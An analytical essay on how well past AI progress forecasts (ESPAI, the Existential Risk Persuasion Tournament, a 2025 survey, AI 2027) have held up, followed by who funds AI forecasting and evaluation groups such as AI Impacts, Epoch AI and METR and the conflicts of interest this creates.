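Calibration is the natural test for a set of forecast dates. If someone gives 10%, 50% and 90% dates for each of many milestones, about one in ten milestones should arrive by their 10% dates, half by their 50% dates and nine in ten by their 90% dates. The test needs many milestones, preferably unrelated ones, but AI milestones tend to arrive together because one better language model can reach a dozen of them at once.

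A tally taken too early makes forecasts look too slow. Suppose a forecaster expects ten milestones in year 10, and they arrive in years 2, 4, 6, 8, 9, 11, 12, 14, 16 and 18. The forecasts have no bias, because half the milestones come early and the rest come late by equal amounts.

| When someone checks | Milestones reached | Average error among those reached |
|---|---|---|
| Year 5 | 2 | 7 years too slow |
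| Year 10 | 5 | 4.2 years too slow |
| Year 18 | 10 | none |

By year 5, two milestones have arrived, and an observer can't know how late the others will be. A fairer check is to add up the probabilities the forecaster gave for each milestone arriving by then and compare the total with the number that arrived. If each of the ten milestones had a 20% chance, the expected number is two, which matches what happened.

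LEAP's question about Millennium problems, for example, can be scored fourteen years before its 2040 deadline because the answer turned out to be yes. A no would have been confirmed only at the deadline.

*Hurtling through 2026* (2026) shows how someone can grade forecasts too early in good faith. Its author checked ten qualitative forecasts for 2026 with five months of the year left, after news of AI proving obscure theorems convinced him that one forecast had been too cautious, but even that case was ambiguous on a closer look. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, which grades Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay, handles the problem better by leaving his forecast of AGI by 2027 open until the deadline passes.

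### Old predictions of human-level AI

The opposite bias affects predictions of human-level AI. Until it arrives, a prediction can be proven wrong only by being too early. The best-known study of these predictions is Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), which examined 95 predictions that gave a date, going back to the 1950s. More than a third predicted human-level AI in roughly 15 to 25 years. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts' predictions closely resembled both non-experts' predictions and predictions that had already failed.

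Grace later found that the comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a misread spreadsheet column. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert judgement, not whether the predictor was an expert, and some people were counted in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was a mistake. When AI Impacts sorted the predictions by occupation, it did find a difference between groups, with AGI researchers giving earlier dates than other AI researchers.

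The collection also contains only published predictions, and people who expect AI soon have more reason to write about it. It shows that many confident people have been wrong, but it can't show how wrong a typical researcher was.

### ESPAI's shorter forecasts

ESPAI's forecasts for individual tasks seem to have missed in both directions. In 2022, respondents expected AI to write simple Python code in about 2027. A year later, respondents expected it in 2025, although GPT-4 could arguably do it already. The forecast was clearly too slow. In 2016, respondents expected robots to fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop worker by about 2022, which was probably too early.

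The "probably" is unavoidable because ESPAI counts a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories "could implement it in less than a year if they chose to". A working system shows that a task is feasible, but the lack of one may only mean that nobody has tried. Even after the forecast dates have passed, it is therefore much easier to show that ESPAI's forecasts were too slow than that they were too fast.

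Revisions offer some indirect evidence. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast dates moved earlier for 21 of the 32 repeated tasks and later for the other 11. If each task had been equally likely to move either way, a split at least this uneven would happen about 11% of the time. The 2023 respondents may have thought the earlier forecasts were too cautious, but they weren't comparing those forecasts with what had happened.

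### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Its organisers have scored the first 38 of its 172 questions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, they report the probabilities that each group had given to four outcomes in AI. The Brier scores in this table treat each outcome as a separate yes-or-no question:

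| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Score | Experts' probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result on MATH, a test of competition problems | 9.3% | 0.82 | 21.4% | 0.62 |
| Result on MMLU, an exam in many subjects | 7.2% | 0.86 | 25% | 0.56 |
| Result on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 0.64 | 43.5% | 0.32 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 0.95 | 8.6% | 0.84 |
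| Average | 9.7% | 0.82 | 24.6% | 0.58 |

Both groups scored far worse than someone would have by answering 50% every time, and the superforecasters scored worst. This record is the basis for the common claim that superforecasters don't understand AI.

The superforecasters did no worse than the experts over all 38 questions, though. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. The superforecasters kept up partly because the experts were even more overoptimistic than they were about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines for capturing carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts.

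The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology. Their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate technology. The experts' better AI scores may show that they understood AI, but a general enthusiasm for technology would have produced the same pattern.

Neither group's individual forecasters beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming that the current trend would continue. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that barely moved, but "no change" would have been a terrible forecast for MATH. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was no evidence that the median beat the trend line.

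This agrees with the work on technology costs, where simple trend rules forecast reasonably well a decade ahead. Forecasters need a good reason to depart from the trend, and most of the tournament's participants seem not to have had one.

### The survey for 2025

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest invited people to forecast AI progress over the following year. Epoch AI analysed the results with the organisers. The 421 forecasters came mostly from the site's newsletter and its followers on X, and half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. They were probably unusually willing to predict fast progress.

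| | Latest value when the survey ran | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research problems (1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
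| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, underestimated progress on two others and overestimated it on one. Some answered before OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the record on FrontierMath from 2% to 24%, so part of the accuracy may come from those who answered afterward.

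On Cybench, many forecasters didn't extrapolate the existing trend. Some also thought companies would avoid publishing high scores because they would look dangerous. On SWE-bench, forecasters expected scores to rise quickly to about 90%, as benchmark scores often do. Epoch AI doubted that faulty questions had held the scores down. A few weeks later, OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems and found that at least 59% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. That is at least 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so the forecasters may have misjudged the benchmark more than the models.

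The forecasts were furthest off on revenue. The $4.7 billion starting figure was out of date, since the companies were earning about $6.4 billion a year by the end of 2024. But many respondents also assumed that revenue would double or triple, when it actually grew 4.8 times. Even tripling the correct starting figure would have given a forecast of only $19.2 billion.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of the dangers from its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The forecasts' average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% to every question, even though two of the three forecasts were above 50%. Three questions are too few to support a firm conclusion, but the results suggest that people who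 forecast test scores well don't necessarily forecast consequences well.

### Grading AI 2027

Most scenarios are too vague to score. "AI 2027", published in April 2025, contains enough numbers for its authors to grade it by pace. If a development takes twenty months instead of the ten in the scenario, the pace is 50%.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026) puts overall progress at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted. At that pace, an event predicted for January 2027, 21 months after the scenario's publication, would take 32 months and arrive in late 2027. The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast, at about $20 billion rather than $18 billion, while its valuation was behind.

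The graders reached 65% by grading each category of prediction and then combining the categories. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The graders prefer the lower figure because seven of the 15 concern computing power, which they consider less informative about AI's abilities. This reason is sensible, but someone who wanted a better grade could also have justified averaging the predictions individually.

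A combined grade can also hide differences between its components. In a discussion on Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that the 80% grade a critic had cited for revenue was an average of revenue, which was ahead of the scenario, and valuation, which was behind.

By August 2026, the AI Futures Project had raised its estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%. It had also stopped counting the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which removed the SWE-bench miss, so some of the improvement may come from the change of method. The biggest error was about public opinion, where polls showed AI to be a much less prominent issue than in the scenario. The group also saw no sign that China's government had merged the country's AI projects, as it did by mid-2026 in the scenario.

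In August, the forecast of how much AI speeds up AI research received one of the worst grades. Zvi quotes the team's later calculation that, if METR's report on Anthropic is right, this acceleration is five months ahead of the scenario. The assessment went from badly behind to well ahead in three months, mostly because of a new estimate. The speedup is very hard to measure, so grades for it are much less reliable than grades for revenue or test scores.

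### Other forecasts on the record

Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, had already written a forecast of the years to 2026 in 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says it could pass for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the first four. That is impressive, but people remember the essay because it did well, and with enough forecasters somebody will do well by luck. The survey for 2025 is better evidence, since he entered it before anyone knew the results. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* (2026), he came 41st of 413, and two colleagues came 10th and 16th. (These are only the staff members who agreed to be named.)

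Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model erred in the other direction, giving a date that was far too late because it underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. A comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective that found her forecasts of spending and chip prices close to what happened. But she had assumed that better algorithms would make training 30% more efficient each year, and the retrospective puts the true figure at 200%. Over five years, the first rate multiplies efficiency by about 4 and the second by about 240. She based the 30% figure mainly on one study of an old image-recognition task, for which researchers had already found most of the easy improvements.

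Some forecasts in Aschenbrenner's essay look too fast. The essay implied that AI companies would be earning revenue at a rate of about $100 billion a year by around mid-2026, but the two-year scorecard found them well behind. The scorecard also marks as wrong his prediction that secret algorithms would give American companies a lasting lead.

The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own predictions from 2018 to 2025 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Without probabilities, the 48% hit rate is a poor measure of skill, because it depends on how bold the predictions were. It would mean good calibration if the forecasters gave each prediction about an even chance, but serious overconfidence if they were 80% sure.

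LEAP's record on AI progress is short, but its forecasts so far have tended to be cautious. In 2025 only 23% of its experts expected models to saturate FrontierMath by the end of 2030, and Epoch AI declared the hardest tier saturated in September 2026. The panel's median forecast for METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 was only about 10% above what Claude Mythos Preview had already reached in the spring, though that forecast may never be scored cleanly because METR is short of hard tasks.

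### From next year to the next few decades

The tournament's organisers tested whether these scores could help people decide whose long-range forecasts to believe. They compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100, and the correlations were all close to zero. The most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the others.

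The survey for 2025 gave a similar result for timelines. People who expected HLMI after 2030 did slightly better than those who expected it by 2030, but the difference could be chance. The typical respondent expected HLMI in 2030 and was about right on benchmarks, so the AI Futures Project observes that a naive reading would put the world on track for HLMI in 2030. But the same reasoning would also support much later dates, because the respondents who expected those were about as accurate.

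Someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is decades away, because they think the benchmarks leave out most of what makes a worker useful. Epoch AI's analysis identifies this as a central disagreement between Eli Lifland, a co-author of "AI 2027", and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued for timelines of several decades. Their predictions of next year's scores won't settle it. Questions about how much work companies hand over to AI, or how much money they save by doing so, would be a better test.

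Short-range scores still help identify people who are careless, overconfident or unaware of existing trends. In the tournament, educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, a far larger gap than the one between experts and superforecasters. The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030, when its organisers can first test whether accuracy over two or three years predicts accuracy over eight.

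## Who pays for forecasting research and what it costs

Forecasts of human-level AI can take decades to check, so the work depends on the few donors willing to wait. About 80% of the grants to AI Impacts whose amounts are public came from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, either directly or through a grant-maker that Moskovitz largely finances.

### AI Impacts' grants

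AI Impacts began on very little. Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, announced two grants that together paid for one part-time researcher until September 2016, with a little left over for workshops and the website. These are the grants on record since then, with those two at the top:

| Date | Donor | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2015 | Future of Humanity Institute | $8,700 | Work until September 2015 |
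| July 2015 | Future of Life Institute | $49,310 | Another year of work |
| December 2016 | Open Philanthropy | $32,000 | General support |
| June 2018 | Open Philanthropy | $100,000 | General support for two years |
| Late 2019 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $70,000 | General support |
| Early 2020 | Tallinn; Jed McCaleb | $40,000; $20,000 | General support |
| November 2020 | Open Philanthropy | $50,000 | General support |
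| Early 2021 | Tallinn; McCaleb | $221,000; $82,000 | General support |
| June 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $364,893 | General support |
| By July 2022 | Future Fund | $250,000 | Not given |
| By July 2022 | Effective Altruism Funds | $75,000 | Not given |
| Late 2022 | Tallinn | $546,000 | General support |
| Between June 2022 and March 2024 | Open Philanthropy | $345,000 | Expert survey |
| 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $620,000 | General support for two years |
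| Late 2023 | Future of Life Institute; Tallinn | $162,000; $179,000 | General support |
| 2026 | Tallinn; Moskovitz | $112,000; $239,000 | General support |

The six Open Philanthropy amounts come from its grant list, *AI Impacts*. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which assesses applications for wealthy donors, lists the gifts from Tallinn, Moskovitz and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur McCaleb. The EA Forum wiki page *AI Impacts (Organisation)* is the source for the Future Fund and Effective Altruism Funds.

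The amounts in the table total about $3.6 million over eleven years. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, gave $1.5 million of this. Its money has come mainly from Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy's funding and Moskovitz's own gift in 2026 make up about 49% of the total. Tallinn gave another 31%.

Some of the donors are also connected. The Future of Life Institute's 2015 grant came from a contest that gave out about $7 million from Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy. Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction* puts Open Philanthropy's share at $1,186,000. Tallinn sits on the institute's board, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Annual Report 2024*.

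The true total is probably higher, because AI Impacts also thanks the Center for Effective Altruism, a company called Fathom Computing and unnamed private donors without saying how much they gave. Donors give the money to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which houses the project. MIRI's tax filings cover the whole institute, so they may not show what AI Impacts spends.

### What the money buys

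By April 2020, AI Impacts had examined 38 trends for discontinuities and received about $260,000 in grants listed up to late 2019, or roughly $7,000 per trend. This figure is very rough because the money also paid for other research and the total excludes private donations, but it suggests that the case studies were cheap. Their low cost also helps explain why they rely so heavily on Wikipedia lists and why errors went uncorrected for years.

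The bounties AI Impacts offered in 2015 were a cheap way to collect cases. *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* (Hsu, 2015) describes two kinds. AI Impacts offered $50 to $500 for a paragraph on an example of abrupt progress, with sources and ideally a series of measurements over time. It also offered $20 to $100 for one sentence, with a link or citation, about somebody who had acted to prevent a risk at least 15 years away. Ten examples of abrupt progress at the top rate would have cost $5,000, about a tenth of that year's grant from the Future of Life Institute. It is unclear how much AI Impacts paid out.

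Surveys cost more. At $50 each, payments for the 2023 round of ESPAI could have reached $138,900 if all 2,778 respondents accepted. Open Philanthropy gave $345,000 for "an expert survey on progress in artificial intelligence", but its description doesn't identify the round. The cost per response depends on which round the grant covered:

| If the grant paid for | Responses | Cost per response |
|---|---|---|
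| The 2023 round | 2,778 | $124 |
| The 2023 round, counting only people who finished | about 2,640 | $131 |
| The 2024 round | 1,580 | $218 |
| Both rounds | 4,358 | $79 |

The dates fit the 2023 round best, which would put the cost at about $130 per completed survey. That may be too low, because general grants probably paid for some of the staff time. No grant in the list names the 2016 or 2022 rounds, so their cost per survey can't be calculated the same way.

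Grace's idea of testing for non-response bias by paying some people much more than $50 would be expensive for AI Impacts. Paying 200 people $500 each would cost $100,000, or 29% of the survey grant. But it would do more to settle the argument about non-response than another thousand replies at the usual rate.

METR's main expense is staff. In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, its founder, Barnes, explains that checking AI companies' safety arguments takes people who might otherwise work at those companies, so METR has to compete with the companies to hire them. METR's report on Anthropic took four researchers eleven weeks, not counting any time they spent on preparation or on writing afterwards.

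### The other organisations

Epoch AI is much bigger than AI Impacts, and its finances are easier to follow. *Our funding* lists every donor of $70,000 or more. The stated amounts total $50.1 million since 2022, of which Coefficient Giving gave $47.8 million, or 96%. Epoch AI's public tracker of data centres received $2.74 million in March 2026, about three-quarters as much as all the traceable grants to AI Impacts.

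Some of the remaining 4% also comes from Moskovitz. Epoch AI lists $646,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2026. The fund's own records give the same total, with $104,000 from Tallinn and $542,000 from Moskovitz.

METR names many donors, including the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. It doesn't say how much each gave, so outsiders can't tell how much it depends on any one of them. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's records show more than $4.3 million from Tallinn since 2023, including $3.2 million to the evaluation team at the Alignment Research Center that became METR.

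The same records show $3.3 million from Tallinn to the AI Futures Project over three years, but not what share of its budget that was. Open Philanthropy's *Safe AI Forum Operating Expenses* mentions a $358,850 grant to the Forecasting Research Institute to define and forecast "tripwire" tests, which are meant to show that an AI has reached a dangerous level of ability. The grant was for a separate project, so it doesn't indicate what the LEAP panel costs or what the institute pays its forecasters in fees and prizes.

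Funding for most of this work grew in 2025 and 2026. These are the gifts that the Survival and Flourishing Fund arranged, by year of the funding round:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | none | none | $351,000 |
| AI Futures Project | $505,000 | $1,535,000, plus $500,000 | $1,305,000 |
| Epoch AI | $600,000 | none | $646,000 |
| METR | $204,000 | $120,000, plus $428,000 | $775,000, plus $1,426,000 |
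| Metaculus | none | $750,000 | none |

The amounts after "plus" are matching pledges, which the donor pays only if the organisation raises money elsewhere. This condition is a modest safeguard against dependence on one person.

The largest change was at Epoch AI. Coefficient Giving gave it $26.1 million in 2026, more than in all previous years together, and most of that came in a single October grant. Moskovitz also joined the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round as a donor in his own name, so the field's two largest donors now partly rely on the same assessors.

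AI Impacts got nothing from the fund's 2024 and 2025 rounds, and its last two-year grant from Open Philanthropy dates from 2023. This funding gap overlaps with the 21 months it took to publish the 2024 survey. A shortage of money may have contributed to the delay, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

### How donors could bias the results

Moskovitz's foundation and Tallinn fund this work because they worry about risks from advanced AI. Their choice of whom to fund can affect what the public learns, even if they never ask for a particular answer.

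Funding most obviously affects which questions researchers ask. The project summary for AI Impacts' grant from the Future of Life Institute, quoted in *AI Researcher Katja Grace* (Kumar, 2016), describes a future in which humans might no longer be in control, and changes that "could be dangerous". ESPAI later asked about human extinction in three different wordings. A donor who cared mainly about wages or privacy might have funded three questions about those instead. Still, nearly all of AI Impacts' grants were for general support, which leaves the choice of questions to the researchers. The survey grant is the only clear exception.

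Hiring is harder to assess, but the field is small and people move between its organizations. Researchers from MIRI and the University of California, Berkeley, founded AI Impacts. Open Philanthropy names Tom Davidson and Ajeya Cotra as the investigators for its 2020 grant to AI Impacts. Both have published influential forecasts, and Cotra now works at METR. People who think the subject is overblown are unlikely to apply for these jobs, so the staff can end up sharing a point of view even if nobody turns skeptics away.

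AI Impacts presents the 2024 survey under the headline "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", and the same page links to a blog post called "Understand why AI is a doom-risk in 39 captivating minutes". A reader could reasonably wonder whether the people running the survey are neutral about its results. Tallinn's money also reaches people who write about forecasts. Through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, he gave $200,000 in 2024 to Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger whose summaries of METR's and OpenAI's findings circulate widely. He gave $807,000 through the fund in 2026 to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. In the same round, he and Moskovitz gave almost $1.5 million to PauseAI Global, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful systems.

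The two donors have also had a financial interest in AI. When Anthropic announced its first funding round in 2021, it named Tallinn as the lead investor and Moskovitz as a participant. Forecasts that powerful AI will arrive soon are useful both to people who want regulation and to people who want to attract investors, so the financial interest doesn't cancel out the first concern.

The safeguards deal with some of these problems better than others. ESPAI has kept nearly the same wording since 2016, so rewording can't explain the 13-year shift between 2022 and 2023. But repeating the questions also preserves any slant they had at the start. Peer reviewers can catch a bad analysis, but they see the questions only after people have answered them. The paper on the 2016 survey, for example, appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2018.

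Open data is a stronger protection, because anyone who suspects that the organisers chose a method to get an early date can redo the analysis, as Adamczewski did. AI Impacts published his reanalysis on its site, even though the merged date he found, 2073, is far less dramatic than 2047.

AI Impacts has also published much that a campaigner would have left out, such as its doubts about the arguments for a sudden jump in AI and the optimism of most researchers it surveyed. Given this record, it seems unlikely that the donors are paying for alarming results.

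The concentration of funding is a poor reason to reject the published figures, but it does raise the question of which figures nobody has paid to collect. University College London's survey, which let researchers name their own main concern, gave a very different impression of what worries them. The best remedy would be for an organisation with different donors to ask the same population ESPAI's questions. The Survival and Flourishing Fund offers a weaker remedy by regularly changing its assessors and letting them support projects outside the donors' priorities, though those priorities still guide the process.

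### Dependence on AI companies

Money from AI companies raises a different problem, because the companies have an interest in how well their models score. Epoch AI has worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. It doesn't publish the fees, but it aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants. It also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks so that its reserves grow when the industry does well, which is when it thinks its work would matter most. When it chooses partners, it considers whether it will keep full editorial control over anything it publishes.

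The best-known dispute is about FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark that OpenAI commissioned from Epoch AI. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems for it did not know that OpenAI was paying for the work and would have access to the problems. The contract stopped Epoch AI from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of OpenAI's o3 model, which far surpassed the previous record on this supposedly independent benchmark.

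In *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025), Epoch AI co-founder Tamay Besiroglu maintained that the benchmark's integrity was intact, but admitted that the organisation "made a mistake" and should have insisted on being open with its contributors. He added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Although none of this shows that OpenAI cheated, outsiders can't check a verbal agreement, and a company could keep to it and still use the problems to choose between versions of a model.

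Epoch AI later went further. In Epoch AI's *What is Epoch*, it acknowledges that OpenAI's exclusive access had reduced confidence in OpenAI's scores. It promises to keep ownership of future benchmarks and to give all AI companies access on equal terms. It has continued to work with OpenAI on FrontierMath, including an audit of the data in 2026, but it now lists these projects publicly. (It may leave out those worth less than $30,000.)

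METR avoids this problem by refusing money from AI companies. It also can't accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies. The companies do give it a significant amount of free use of their models, which it needs for its tests and would otherwise have to buy.

METR depends more heavily on access, because Anthropic controlled both what METR's researchers could see and how much of it they could publish. Mother Jones reports that critics had already questioned whether METR could act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. An evaluator that offends a company may not be invited back, and that risk could make its reports milder even if nobody asks for changes. This effect is hard to measure because readers can't see what a less cautious evaluator would have written.

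There are personal connections too. One co-author of the Anthropic report received a job offer from the company during the project and declined it. METR disclosed this, and under its updated rules such a person would now have to withdraw from the work. It also disclosed that no employee held Anthropic shares at the time, but it has acknowledged that some staff have close friends or other strong social ties at AI companies. Cotra is married to Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board. (Mother Jones has a conflict of its own, which it discloses: its parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

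METR replies that it refuses the companies' money and tries to be open about the terms of each investigation because it considers it "extremely important to minimize pressures" of this kind. That openness has limits. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) says its confidentiality rules cover relationships with AI companies and funding, among other subjects. Some secrecy is unavoidable for anyone who handles a company's unreleased models.

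Anthropic has compared outside evaluators to bank examiners, who have a legal right to inspect a bank's records. It says it is giving six METR staff access similar to an employee's, but METR can see only what Anthropic allows. State laws and agreements between the companies and the White House are slowly creating requirements for independent audits, but for now each company decides which evaluators to admit and on what terms.
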